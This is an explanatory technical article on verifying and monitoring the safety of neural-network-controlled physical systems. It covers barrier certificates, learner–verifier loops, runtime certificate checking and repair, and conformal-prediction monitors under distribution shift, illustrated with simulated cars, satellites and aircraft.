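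Training penalises the network for violating the conditions. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) penalise their network when *h* is too low in a safe state, too high in an unsafe state, or falls too fast after a safe action. The states must be labelled before training, but some dangers are hard to define. Their example is tailgating, which most drivers recognise but few could specify in numbers. They therefore infer the labels by comparing the states an expert visits in demonstrations with those an unprotected controller would visit.

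Even a total penalty of zero shows only that the conditions hold in the sampled states. To extend the result to all states, researchers pair the training program, called the learner, with a verifier:

1. The learner trains a candidate certificate on sampled states.
2. The verifier searches the whole state space for a state that violates one of the conditions.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to its training data and produces a new candidate.
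4. If it proves that no such state exists, the candidate is a valid certificate.

The verifier is often an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) describes how the solver searches for a state that satisfies the negation of the certificate's conditions. If it finds one, it returns "sat" along with that state, which is the counterexample. If it returns "unsat", no such state exists, so the conditions hold everywhere in the state space.

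*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes combining an imprecise learner with a formal verifier as unintuitive, but reports that it works on a surprising range of problems. The result's soundness depends only on the verifier, so a badly trained candidate wastes time but cannot be accepted as a proof.

### Why checking every state becomes so expensive

Suppose an engineer checks 100 values of each state variable. The car has two variables, which makes 10,000 combinations. The pendulum from the previous section has four, which makes 100 million. An aircraft model with seven has 10<sup>14</sup>, which would take about three years to check at a million per second. Even then, the states between those values would be unchecked. Safety verification by simulation has the same problem because the number of simulations grows exponentially with the number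 of variables, according to *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026).

Modern verifiers check whole regions of states at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that starts with a box of states and a quantity that must be positive throughout it. The verifier computes a linear function that lies below this quantity everywhere in the box. If the linear function's lowest value in the box is positive, the box passes. Otherwise the verifier cuts the box in half and checks each half, because a linear function fits more closely over a smaller region. A graphics processor can check tens of thousands of boxes in parallel.

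Limits on the control action barely complicate this check. Because the third condition is linear in *u*, the most favourable action always lies at a corner of the permitted range. For the car, the verifier would only need to consider full braking and full acceleration.

Splitting boxes only delays the exponential growth. Halving a box once along every variable produces 4 boxes for the car, which has two variables, and 512 for a plant with nine. Halving them all again produces 16 and 262,144. The verifier splits only the boxes that have not yet passed, so it may need far fewer boxes, but it can still run out of time and return neither a proof nor a counterexample.

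Some training methods make certificates easier to verify. Li and colleagues warn that the learner–verifier loop can produce networks that are hard to verify, and recommend using the verifier's own bounds as a training signal. In one drone example, this made verification five times faster. Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine training and verification. Their training penalty covers entire sets of states instead of samples, so a penalty of zero proves that the certificate is valid.

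They tested this on thirteen systems with two to nine variables, and all ten training runs on each system yielded a valid certificate. FOSSIL, a tool built on the learner-verifier loop, succeeded in seven of ten runs on a six-variable system and eight of ten on an eight-variable one. On the eight-variable system, it needed 17 rounds on average.

Difficulty depended on more than the number of variables. Their method needed about 1,800 training steps on average for a two-variable system with non-polynomial equations, compared with 400 for a nine-variable system. All these systems were small sets of equations, and none included a camera image, which would add thousands of variables.

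### Safe but stuck

A valid filter can keep a system safe and still prevent it from doing its job. For example, a robot might move at whatever velocity its controller commands, and the controller might steer it straight towards a goal directly behind a round pillar. At the pillar's edge, the filter blocks any motion towards the pillar's centre. The commanded velocity points entirely in that direction, so the nearest permitted velocity is zero. The robot stops there permanently, even though the barrier function satisfies all three conditions.

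A small push to one side would free this robot, so its resting point is unstable. Other combinations of controller and obstacle create stable resting points, which attract the robot from a surrounding region. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such points for controllers that would always reach the goal without a filter. It also covers filtered systems that circle forever or drift away without limit.

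Engineers can add a Lyapunov condition to the quadratic program to require progress towards the goal, but they have to let the filter relax this condition whenever it conflicts with safety. Dawson and colleagues point out that the combined program still deadlocks where no safe direction leads closer to the goal.

The trouble arises partly because developers usually train the network first and add the filter afterwards, with a hand-chosen value of *α*. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, train the two together. The final layer of their network tests whether the raw output is permitted. If not, it calculates candidate actions on the edges of the permitted set and selects the nearest one that meets every constraint, so no quadratic program has to run during operation. A second network adjusts *α* according to the state. The resulting commands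 can jump, which the usual theorem does not allow, so Zhao and colleagues proved forward invariance using a broader definition of a solution.

In simulation, a robot had to pass three obstacles to reach a goal. With *α* = 0.1, a conventional filter was so cautious that the robot never arrived. With *α* = 10, the robot arrived with a score of 379 for deviating from the original commands. The jointly trained controller scored 226 on average and violated no constraint. A network that had learned the constraints only through penalties violated them in 2.7% of tests, which shows why the final layer is needed. In another run, a separately trained network steered the robot into the space between two obstacles, and its filter reacted too late to keep the robot from getting stuck, while the jointly trained network steered around them. However, the engineer must still supply a barrier function that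 is valid under the control limits, which is the hardest part of the design.

Chen and colleagues address the resting points directly. They simulate the filtered system from many starting positions, measure how far it remains from the goal, and adjust the controller, *α* and the way the filter measures distance to reduce the remaining distance to the goal. A Lyapunov condition restricts every adjustment so that the controller would still reach the goal without the filter.

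This method was tested on a robot in a walled area with five obstacles. The original controller produced three stable resting points and one unstable one. After training, only unstable ones remained, and the robot reached the goal from every sampled starting position. Tuning could not have removed the resting points altogether. With a linear controller and a single obstacle in open space, the best possible result is one unstable resting point. The stability conditions also apply only to linear plants with linear controllers, so they do not yet cover neural network controllers.

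## How can a certificate be checked or repaired while the system runs?

A barrier certificate proves safety only if its conditions hold in every state, and a verifier may run out of time before proving this for a large neural certificate. Even a finished proof covers only the obstacles the engineers knew about. Both problems are smaller while the system runs, because it is in one known state and can reach only a limited set of others within the next few seconds. A runtime monitor can check the certificate in just those states. If a new obstacle has made part of the certificate wrong, a program can repair that part and keep the rest.

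### Checking only the states within reach

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, built a monitor of this kind. At each reading, it computes a region, which they call a cone, containing every state the system could reach within a short horizon, and then runs a verifier on it. As in Simplex, the monitor needs only the range of the controller's possible commands, not any other information about the controller.

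Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 100 metres from an obstacle, and its acceleration stays between −5 and +3 m/s². One second later, its speed will be between 15 and 23 m/s and the gap will be between 78.5 and 82.5 metres. For now, the monitor only needs to consider speeds and distances within these ranges.

Henzinger and colleagues compare grids to show how much this reduces the work. On the previous section's grid of 100 values per variable, a plant with six variables has a trillion points to check, while a single path through the same space has only about 100. The actual reduction is smaller because the exact path is unknown, so the monitor has to check a cone around it. But a region that spans a tenth of each variable's range fills only a millionth of a six-dimensional space.

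### How far ahead the monitor has to look

The safety horizon *h*<sub>s</sub> is the time that the fail-safe, such as a backup controller, needs to make the system safe, and *ε* is the time between two readings. The monitor is sound if, whenever it reports no problem, the certificate's conditions hold along the system's path for at least the next *h*<sub>s</sub>. Henzinger and colleagues proved that the monitor is sound if each check covers the next 2*ε* + *h*<sub>s</sub> and finishes within *ε*.

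The two extra periods allow for the monitor's own delay. Let the car's monitor take a reading every 0.1 s, and let the fail-safe need 4 s, the time in which full braking stops the car from 20 m/s:

1. A reading arrives at time 0, and the check may take until 0.1 s.
2. The next reading arrives at 0.1 s, and its check may take until 0.2 s. Until then, the first result is the latest one available.
3. If the second check finds a violation, the fail-safe starts at 0.2 s at the latest and needs the following 4 s.

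The first check must therefore have covered everything up to 4.2 s. If a check takes longer than one period, the monitor can run several in parallel, but must then look further ahead to make up for the delay.

### The linear pieces of a ReLU network

The verifier in this monitor handles certificates built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive, and passes that input on. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. The network divides the state space into pieces, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons that occurs. No neuron switches within a piece, so the network is linear there.

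The car's barrier function, *h* = *d* − *v*²/10, is curved, but two such neurons can approximate it for speeds up to 30 m/s:

*h* = *d* − *v* − 2·max(0, *v* − 10) − 2·max(0, *v* − 20)

This function matches the original at 0, 10, 20 and 30 m/s and is slightly lower in between, so it never overstates the margin. It has three pieces. On the boundary of the safe set, where *h* = 0, the third barrier condition requires that some available command keep *h* from falling. The best command is full braking:

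| Speed (m/s) | *h* in this piece | d*h*/d*t* under full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | *d* − *v* | 5 − *v* |
| 10 to 20 | *d* − 3*v* + 20 | 15 − *v* |
| 20 to 30 | *d* − 5*v* + 60 | 25 − *v* |

Because each rate is linear, the verifier only has to check the two ends of each piece. The rate is always negative at the upper end, so the certificate is invalid. At 18 m/s and a gap of 34 metres, for example, *h* is zero and falls even under full braking. The car would still stop in time, since it needs only 32.4 metres, so a violated certificate does not always mean danger. A car that never exceeds 5 m/s would never reach the part of the certificate that is faulty.

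Replacing *v* with 2*v* in the formula makes all three pieces valid, but the car must then keep 60 metres at 20 m/s instead of 40. With pieces only 1 m/s wide, 42 metres would be enough. Larger networks can therefore certify larger safe sets, but they have more pieces to check. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) counted the pieces along the boundary for a spacecraft with six state variables. A network with two layers of 8 neurons had 2,868, and one with two layers of 16 had more than 200,000, even though the training mildly discouraged extra pieces. Discouraging them more strongly cut the number from 6,371 to 627 for a network with four layers of 8 neurons, without shrinking the certified region.

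The monitor of Henzinger and colleagues avoids most of these pieces:

1. It extends the cone step by step. If the cone does not touch an unsafe state within the horizon, the check is complete.
2. If it does, the monitor searches along the line from the current state to that unsafe state for a point where *h* = 0, and identifies the piece that contains it.
3. It checks the barrier conditions in that piece, which takes only a small set of linear inequalities.
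4. It moves on to neighbouring pieces, which differ in the mode of a single neuron, and skips any that lie outside the cone.
5. If a piece fails, the monitor triggers the fail-safe.

### The satellite experiment

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another and must stay within its line of sight. The state consists of three relative positions and three relative velocities, and the controller issues a command every 0.1 s. For each of four certificates, they ran 323 traces from random starting states and also tried to verify the certificate in full with SEEV, the verifier of Zhang and colleagues.

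| Certificate network | Full verification | Traces flagged, 40-step horizon | Traces flagged, 200-step horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | valid, 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 | valid, 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 | no result after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 | invalid, 6 s | 5 | 181 |

The monitor never flagged the two valid certificates. It also found faults in the 8-layer certificate, for which full verification had reached no result. Full verification can be quick when it rejects a certificate, as with the 16-layer network, because one counterexample is enough.

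The number of flags rises with the horizon because the cone grows. At 200 steps, or 20 seconds, the cone includes many states that the satellite would not have visited, and a fault in any of them raises the alarm. A longer horizon therefore gives an earlier warning but interrupts more flights that might have ended well.

Checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, which is under a sixth of the control interval. But the soundness proof holds only if every check finishes in time. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks may take longer near the boundary, where the cone meets many pieces. A late alarm would also do the most harm there.

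Verification before deployment is also getting faster, so the time-outs that motivate online checking may become rarer. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) applies the linear bounds and repeated splitting described in the previous section to a certificate and its gradient. The method verified five of the paper's six certificates in 2 to 145 seconds and the sixth in 36 minutes. On two of these certificates, an SMT solver took 635 and 1,820 seconds, while the new method took 1.7 and 5.8. The solver timed out on two others. The networks use smooth neurons instead of ReLUs, so these times are not comparable with those for the satellite.

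### What the online check takes for granted

The monitor replaces a proof over all states with many small proofs, but each depends on a model of the plant, which in the satellite experiment was a linearised model of orbital motion. The monitor uses the model both to predict which states the system can reach and to check those states. On a steep downhill road, the car might accelerate faster than the assumed 3 m/s² and leave the cone, so the monitor would have checked the wrong states. On a wet road, the car would stay inside the cone, but the check would be based on stronger braking than the car could achieve.

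The fail-safe must also work within the safety horizon. Henzinger and colleagues note that the fail-safe may act too late if the system is already about to leave the safe set when the monitor detects the fault.

Other monitors need no plant model because they test the certificate against the system's observed behavior. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for systems with random disturbances. In its certificates, unlike those above, higher values indicate greater risk. The value is at least 1 in unsafe states, and its expected value must never rise. If these conditions hold, a system that starts at 0.1 has at most a 10% chance of ever becoming unsafe. The monitor accumulates evidence against the certificate whenever the value rises, and raises an alarm when that evidence has grown by a chosen factor. With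 a factor of 20, the probability of a false alarm during a run is at most 5%.

This monitor tests whether the certificate is still credible, not whether an accident is coming. If the value climbs steadily from 0.1 to 1, the evidence grows only tenfold even at the most sensitive permitted setting, so the system becomes unsafe without an alarm. This is consistent with the certificate, which allowed for failure in one run out of ten. Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a robot policy that turns images and instructions into movements. Combined with a preset intervention, the monitor reduced unsafe runs and added 0.43 milliseconds per step.

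### From detecting faults to repairing them

The states in which a certificate fails are also useful training data. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) used pairs of successive readings to estimate how fast *h* changes, so they needed no plant model either. They collected the states that violated a barrier condition and retrained both the controller and the certificate on them. In simulation, a delivery drone flying among 1,024 others avoided unsafe states 93.99% of the time before retraining and 99.13% after retraining on 548 flagged states. Retraining on 878 states from a simpler monitor, which recorded only unsafe states, raised the figure to only 96.61%. This may be because the certificate can reveal a mistake before it leads to a collision.

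Yu and colleagues give no guarantee for the retrained networks. Even after the repair, the certificate's condition on the rate of change held only about 91% of the time.

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, restore a formal guarantee after a new obstacle has appeared. They have in mind places such as mines, where the surroundings rarely change but a new obstacle tends to stay. Their program draws a box around the obstacle, keeps the old controller and certificate outside it, and looks for a new certificate inside. It tries up to three methods, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

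1. **Change the last layer.** The earlier layers of a neural certificate compute a set of features, and the last layer adds them up with certain weights. The program keeps the features and changes only the weights, much as replacing *v* with 2*v* repaired the car's certificate. For fixed features, the barrier conditions are linear in the weights, so a standard linear program can find suitable ones.
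2. **Adjust the controller as well.** If no weights satisfy all the conditions, the program alters the controller inside the box to reduce the remaining violations, then solves for the weights again.
3. **Retrain inside the box.** If that fails too, the program trains a new controller and a new certificate for the box alone.

In the first two methods, the linear program checks the conditions on a grid, with a safety margin large enough to cover the states between grid points. A small box keeps the grid small, although the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

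In discrete time, a barrier function must keep at least a fixed fraction of its value from one step to the next, including when the system crosses the edge of the box and switches from one certificate to the other. The program may multiply the new certificate by any positive constant to meet this condition. Suppose the fraction is one half. If *h* is at most 4 just before entry and the new certificate is at least 1 just after it, the constant must be at least 2. If the new certificate is at most 2 just before exit and *h* is at least 3 just after it, the constant can be at most 3. Any constant from 2 to 3 then works. If the lower limit were above the upper limit, this check would fail even though each certificate was valid in its own region.

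### How long a repair takes

Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four simulated systems: two small nonlinear benchmarks (B1 and B2), an underpowered car that has to climb a hill, and a pendulum. Their program repaired the certificate in all twenty cases. Retraining from scratch succeeded in only three and exceeded its two-hour limit in the other seventeen.

| System | Retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, later obstacles |
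|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 to 15 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11 to 54 s |
| Hill-climbing car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 28 to 29 s |
| Pendulum | over 2 hours | 932 s | 83 to 86 s |

Lv and colleagues report that repair was on average 17.3 times faster than retraining in the three cases where retraining succeeded, with a range of 3.5 to 26 times. Later repairs were faster because the program could start from a certificate it had already adapted to an obstacle. For the car and the pendulum, repairs that started from the original certificate never worked without local retraining. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original ones.

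The size of the box also affects how long the repair takes and whether it succeeds. For the pendulum's third obstacle, the first method took 14.5 seconds with the standard box. With a box 1.2 times as large, the program also had to adjust the controller, which brought the total to 160 seconds. At 0.6 times the standard size, every method failed on all four systems.

The alternative to a repair is shielding, in which a monitor corrects the controller whenever the system approaches the obstacle. Over 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, shielding took 573 seconds of computation and 97% of runs succeeded, while repair took 96 seconds and all runs succeeded. At that rate, shielding uses more computation than repair after about 33 runs. For B2 with two obstacles, it does so after about 180 runs. Lv and colleagues therefore recommend shielding for obstacles that soon disappear.

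Repair is also too slow for an obstacle that is already close. The crate that fell in front of the car in the first section was 1.5 seconds away, and the fastest repair took almost 11 seconds. Until the repair is complete, the system has to stop, stay away from the area or rely on a backup controller. The new guarantee assumes that the sensors have located the obstacle correctly and that the plant model is accurate. If engineers know how large the errors can be, they can enlarge the obstacle in the model or the safety margins to cover them.

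## Can a coming violation be predicted from data alone?

Most of the monitors described so far depend on a model of the plant. Engineers who have no trustworthy model but have recordings of many past runs can train a network to forecast the system's future states, and raise an alarm when the forecast looks dangerous. Some forecasts will be wrong, so the monitor needs a bound on their error. Conformal prediction computes this bound from the forecaster's errors on earlier runs and gives a probability that the next error will stay within it.

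### Ranking past errors

Suppose a network uses the car's recent motion to forecast the smallest gap to the obstacle over the next two seconds. Engineers run it on 99 recorded drives not used in training, called the calibration data, and note how much it overestimated the gap in each. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th is 4 metres, the next forecast will overestimate the gap by at most 4 metres with at least 90% probability.

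The proof ranks the next error together with the 99 old ones. If the errors are exchangeable, so that their order carries no information, the new one is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It is no larger than 4 metres if it ranks among the lowest 90, which has probability 90/100. The argument does not depend on how the network works or how its errors are distributed, so a poor forecaster has the same coverage as a good one, but a wider bound.

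For *k* calibration errors and a permitted failure probability *δ*, the bound *C* is the *p*th smallest error, where

*p* = ⌈(*k* + 1)(1 − *δ*)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If *p* is larger than *k*, no finite bound exists. Coverage of 90% therefore takes at least 9 calibration runs, 99% takes 99, and 99.9% takes 999.

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) stress in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* that this coverage is an average over the random choice of both the calibration runs and the new run. If the 99 recorded drives happened to be easy, the bound might cover only 85% of later drives.

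### From an error bound to an alarm

Lindemann and colleagues built a runtime monitor on this bound. Engineers give it a requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One formula might require the gap to always stay above zero for the next two seconds, and another might require a car that drifts from the centre of its lane to return within five seconds. Each trajectory has a robustness value, which measures the margin by which it meets the requirement and is negative if the trajectory violates it. For the requirement on the gap, the robustness value is the smallest gap during the two seconds.

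The monitor works in four steps:

1. A neural network forecasts the trajectory from the states observed so far.
2. The monitor computes the robustness value of the forecast.
3. It subtracts the error bound *C*, which engineers have calculated from calibration runs by comparing forecast robustness values with actual ones.
4. It raises an alarm if the result is not above zero.

With a bound of 4 metres, a forecast gap of 6 metres leaves a margin of 2 metres and causes no alarm. A forecast gap of 3 metres leaves a margin of −1 metre and sets off the alarm, even though the forecast contains no collision.

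A violation without an alarm can happen only if the forecast was too optimistic by more than *C*, so it happens in at most 10% of runs. This is a share of all runs, not of the violations, so if 5% of runs end in a collision, a monitor could miss every one of them and still satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee does not limit false alarms. It also covers only one check at a fixed moment, so a monitor that repeats the check ten times a second has many more chances to be wrong during a drive.

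Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect method, which bounds the error of the forecast state at each future step and then finds the worst robustness value possible within those bounds. Engineers can use it to see which part of a requirement is at risk of being violated, but it needs far more data because the permitted failure probability is divided among the bounds. For 95% coverage over 200 steps, each bound has to hold with a probability of 99.975%, which takes at least 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the direct method.

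Both methods were tested on a simulated F-16 performing a manoeuvre to avoid the ground, using 5,680 calibration runs. The aircraft had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. The direct method's 95% bound covered 96 of 100 test runs, and neither method missed a violation. Only 200 calibration runs were available for a simulated car in a long bend, so only the direct method was used there. Across two neural controllers and two requirements, its bound covered between 92 and 98 of 100 test runs, and at most two runs in 100 violated a requirement without an alarm.

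### Widening the bound for a shift of limited size

All these test runs used the same simulator settings as the calibration runs. In fog, the car's forecaster may be off by more than 4 metres much more often than one time in ten. Exchangeability also fails if a controller reacts to the monitor, because the new trajectories no longer resemble the recorded ones.

If engineers know an upper limit on how far conditions will shift, they can widen the error bound in advance. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) does this for a family of statistical distances. The simplest is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is at most *ε* = 0.05, an error bound that covers 95% of cases in the calibration conditions covers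 at least 90% in the new ones. The engineers therefore use the 95th smallest of their 99 errors instead of the 90th. For *ε* = 0.09, they need the 99th, the largest. If *ε* is 0.10 or more, no finite bound can guarantee 90% coverage, because the shift could make the errors in a tenth of all forecasts arbitrarily large.

Small physical changes can use up much of this allowance. Zhao and colleagues simulated a robot arm that shows a box to a human inspector and then puts it down. When they moved the box's starting area by one centimetre along each axis, the estimated distance between the old and new forecast errors was 0.05 to 0.08. In a simpler example based on the F-16, they raised the standard deviation of the random noise in altitude from 3 feet to 3.5, and the estimated distance was 0.142. The ordinary direct method missed its 80% coverage target, while the widened bound reached it.

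They also reduced the data the indirect method needs. They scale the errors at all steps and keep only the largest one from each run, so a single bound covers the whole forecast instead of a separate bound for each step.

The weak point is *ε*, which Zhao and colleagues estimated from hundreds of runs in the shifted conditions. Engineers usually do not have such runs before deployment. Zhao and colleagues suggest treating *ε* as a tuning parameter, but the guarantee then holds only if the chosen value is large enough. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the same kind of widened bound and overrides a learned controller when the worst-case robustness value turns negative.

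Under covariate shift, engineers can reweight the calibration errors. If fog rises from 5% of drives to 30%, each foggy calibration drive should count six times as much and each clear one about 0.74 times as much. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate these weights from limited deployment data in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*. Reweighting fails under concept shift, and the weights must be very accurate.

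### Adjusting the bound after every forecast

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption about the size of the shift. Their method checks each forecast once the true outcome is available and corrects the bound accordingly. It replaces the fixed failure probability *δ* with a working level *δ*<sub>*t*</sub>, which it updates by the rule

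*δ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *δ*<sub>*t*</sub> + *γ*(*δ* − *e*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the outcome fell outside the bound (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit), and *γ* is a step size. With *δ* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the next bound, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level settles only if about one forecast in ten misses. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) describes a version that moves the bound itself. For the car, the bound might grow by 45 centimetres after a miss and shrink by 5 centimetres after a hit.

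The long-run guarantee holds for any sequence of data. If the level falls below 0, the bound becomes infinite, so the next forecast cannot miss and the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the next forecast must miss and the level falls. The level thus always stays between −*γ* and 1 + *γ*. Its total change over *T* forecasts is *γ* times the difference between *δT* and the number of misses, so that difference cannot grow without limit. For the share of misses *m*<sub>*T*</sub> among the first *T* forecasts, this gives

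|*m*<sub>*T*</sub> − *δ*| ≤ (max(*δ*<sub>1</sub>, 1 − *δ*<sub>1</sub>) + *γ*)/(*Tγ*)

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. Only an excess of misses matters for safety, and the same argument gives a tighter limit on that excess, (*δ*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*)/*γ* misses. With the numbers above and a starting level of 0.1, there can be at most 21 misses more than one in ten, or 121 among the first 1,000 forecasts.

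Gibbs and Candès tested the method on vote counts from about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 presidential election, arranged by time zone from east to west. A fixed 90% bound lost coverage whenever the count moved into a new time zone, but the adaptive bound stayed close to 90% throughout. The adaptive bound also maintained its coverage on stock-market volatility, including that of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

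The method needs the true outcome after every forecast. A vehicle gets this automatically, because it measures the actual gap two seconds after predicting it.

### Why an average does not protect any one moment

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the adaptive guarantee as weaker than the original because it promises coverage only on average over the stream of data. Suppose the car makes ten forecasts a second and drives into fog, where every forecast is too optimistic. Starting from a level of 0.1, the method can miss 23 times in a row before the level drops below zero and forces an alarm. That takes 2.3 seconds, during which a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 46 metres, more than its braking distance. The real delay is longer, since the monitor can score a two-second forecast only after two seconds. This run of misses is within the guarantee, which allows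 up to 21 extra misses at any time.

A step size of 0.05 would cut the run of misses to three. But each miss would then move the level by 4.5 percentage points, and Gibbs and Candès warn that a large step size can make the method swing between bounds that are too wide and too narrow. In theory, a method could achieve 90% coverage without using the data, by issuing an infinite bound nine times out of ten and an impossible one the tenth time. Gibbs and Candès proved that coverage at a single step is close to the target on average if the distribution shifts slowly, but their proof doesn't cover sudden shifts, such as a car entering a fog bank.

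The average also counts every miss equally, whether an overestimate exceeds the bound by 10 centimetres or 10 metres. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) notes that the standard method controls how often violations occur but not how severe they are, and proposes a version that controls both.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses the risky period at the start. Its monitor begins with the most pessimistic bound it is allowed to use, so the fallback controller takes over earlier, and it relaxes the bound only as data accumulate. The paper proves that, with high probability, the share of missed forecasts within a single run stays within a limit, but the proof again requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs.

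### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) combines the adaptive bound with a forecaster that improves over time. The monitor forecasts the next five steps, computes the robustness value, and raises an alarm when that value is smaller than the bound. It also saves the stretches in which the forecast was badly wrong. Engineers later train additional forecasters on groups of similar stretches, and the monitor selects the one that best fits the current situation. The old forecaster is kept because one retrained on corridor corners became worse on the straights.

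The researchers tested the monitor on two simulated vehicles with neural controllers. One was a small car that used 21 laser distance readings to steer through a corridor 1.5 metres wide. They removed five of the readings or added noise of up to a metre. The other was a race car trained with one other vehicle on the track and tested with up to five. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and the second is the share of alarms that were justified.

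| Monitor | Five readings missing | Noisy readings | Five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without a bound | 48% / 100% | 79% / 97% | 82% / 71% |
| Fixed conformal bound | 56% / 85% | 90% / 79% | 90% / 67% |
| Adaptive bound | 56% / 92% | 96% / 61% | 97% / 54% |
| Adaptive bound with new forecasters | 94% / 76% | 98% / 79% | 98% / 59% |

The full monitor predicted almost all violations, on average 4.8 to 4.9 steps ahead, where the maximum was five. But it also raised false alarms, which made up 41% of all alarms for the race car.

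With five readings missing, the fixed bound still covered 88% of forecasts, close to the 90% target, but the monitor predicted only 56% of the violations. The adaptive bound did no better, since the overall miss rate was already near its target and there was little to correct. Coverage can evidently be good on average even when the misses cluster in the situations that end in a crash. Only the new forecasters solved this problem, and engineers can't train them until the vehicle has met the new conditions.

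Lin and colleagues also measured the shift in their forecast errors as a total variation distance, which was 0.17 to 0.25 for the small car and 0.31 to 0.45 for the race car. Even on data from the training conditions, it was 0.14 and 0.16. For a target of 90% coverage, the guarantee for Zhao and colleagues' widened bound holds only if this distance is below 0.10, so it did not apply in any of the tests. Lin and colleagues report that the widened bound covered only 36% to 52% of forecasts, fewer than the fixed bound. That result is hard to interpret, because widening a bound calculated from the same errors cannot reduce its coverage.

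In all these experiments, the monitor received perfect information about the map, the obstacles and the vehicle's state. A real vehicle would have to estimate them, possibly with the same sensors that had failed.

### A safety filter that adapts its threshold

An adaptive bound can also determine when a backup controller takes over. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies such a bound to a safety filter that works from camera images. A network trained to approximate Hamilton–Jacobi reachability estimates a safety value for each possible action. The usual design lets the task controller act while this value stays above a fixed threshold, and otherwise switches to a learned backup. The fixed threshold is unreliable wherever the network's estimates are poor.

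The ACoFi filter compares each estimate with an updated one computed from the next image. It applies the rule of Gibbs and Candès to the overestimates to obtain a bound *q* on them, then adds *q* to the threshold, so the backup takes over sooner after a series of overestimates. If the estimates are accurate, *q* can fall to zero.

Huriot and colleagues first tested ACoFi on a simulated car that had to pass two obstacles. They then varied its speed, its steering or both at random, which had not happened in training. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of about 600.

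| Condition | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Backup steps, fixed threshold | Backup steps, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Varying speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Varying steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

The car reached all its goals under every policy. In a harder environment with movable obstacles, the unprotected controller reached 5.9 goals per 1,000 steps and spent 287 steps in states rated unsafe. A filter with a fixed threshold reduced these to 1.2 goals and 140 unsafe steps. ACoFi, with a target miss rate of 10%, reached 0.8 goals with 20 unsafe steps. Adding a filter caused most of the drop in goals reached, and ACoFi's adaptive threshold lowered the number comparatively little further.

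Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft. In the first experiment they set the target miss rate to 20%, which in the long run would permit 120 bad steps in every 600, far more than they observed. They assume only that the backup is the safest policy the network can provide, not that it is safe.

A more basic limitation is that the network supplies both the estimate and the value used to check it. Huriot and colleagues assume that errors in the learned value accompany changes in actual safety. But if the network fails to recognise an obstacle, both of its estimates may be too high by the same amount, and the filter finds no error to correct. The experiments also relied on the network's own safety value, counting a step as unsafe when that value was too low rather than when the car hit something.

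## Can a network's inputs and internal activity show that a prediction is unreliable?

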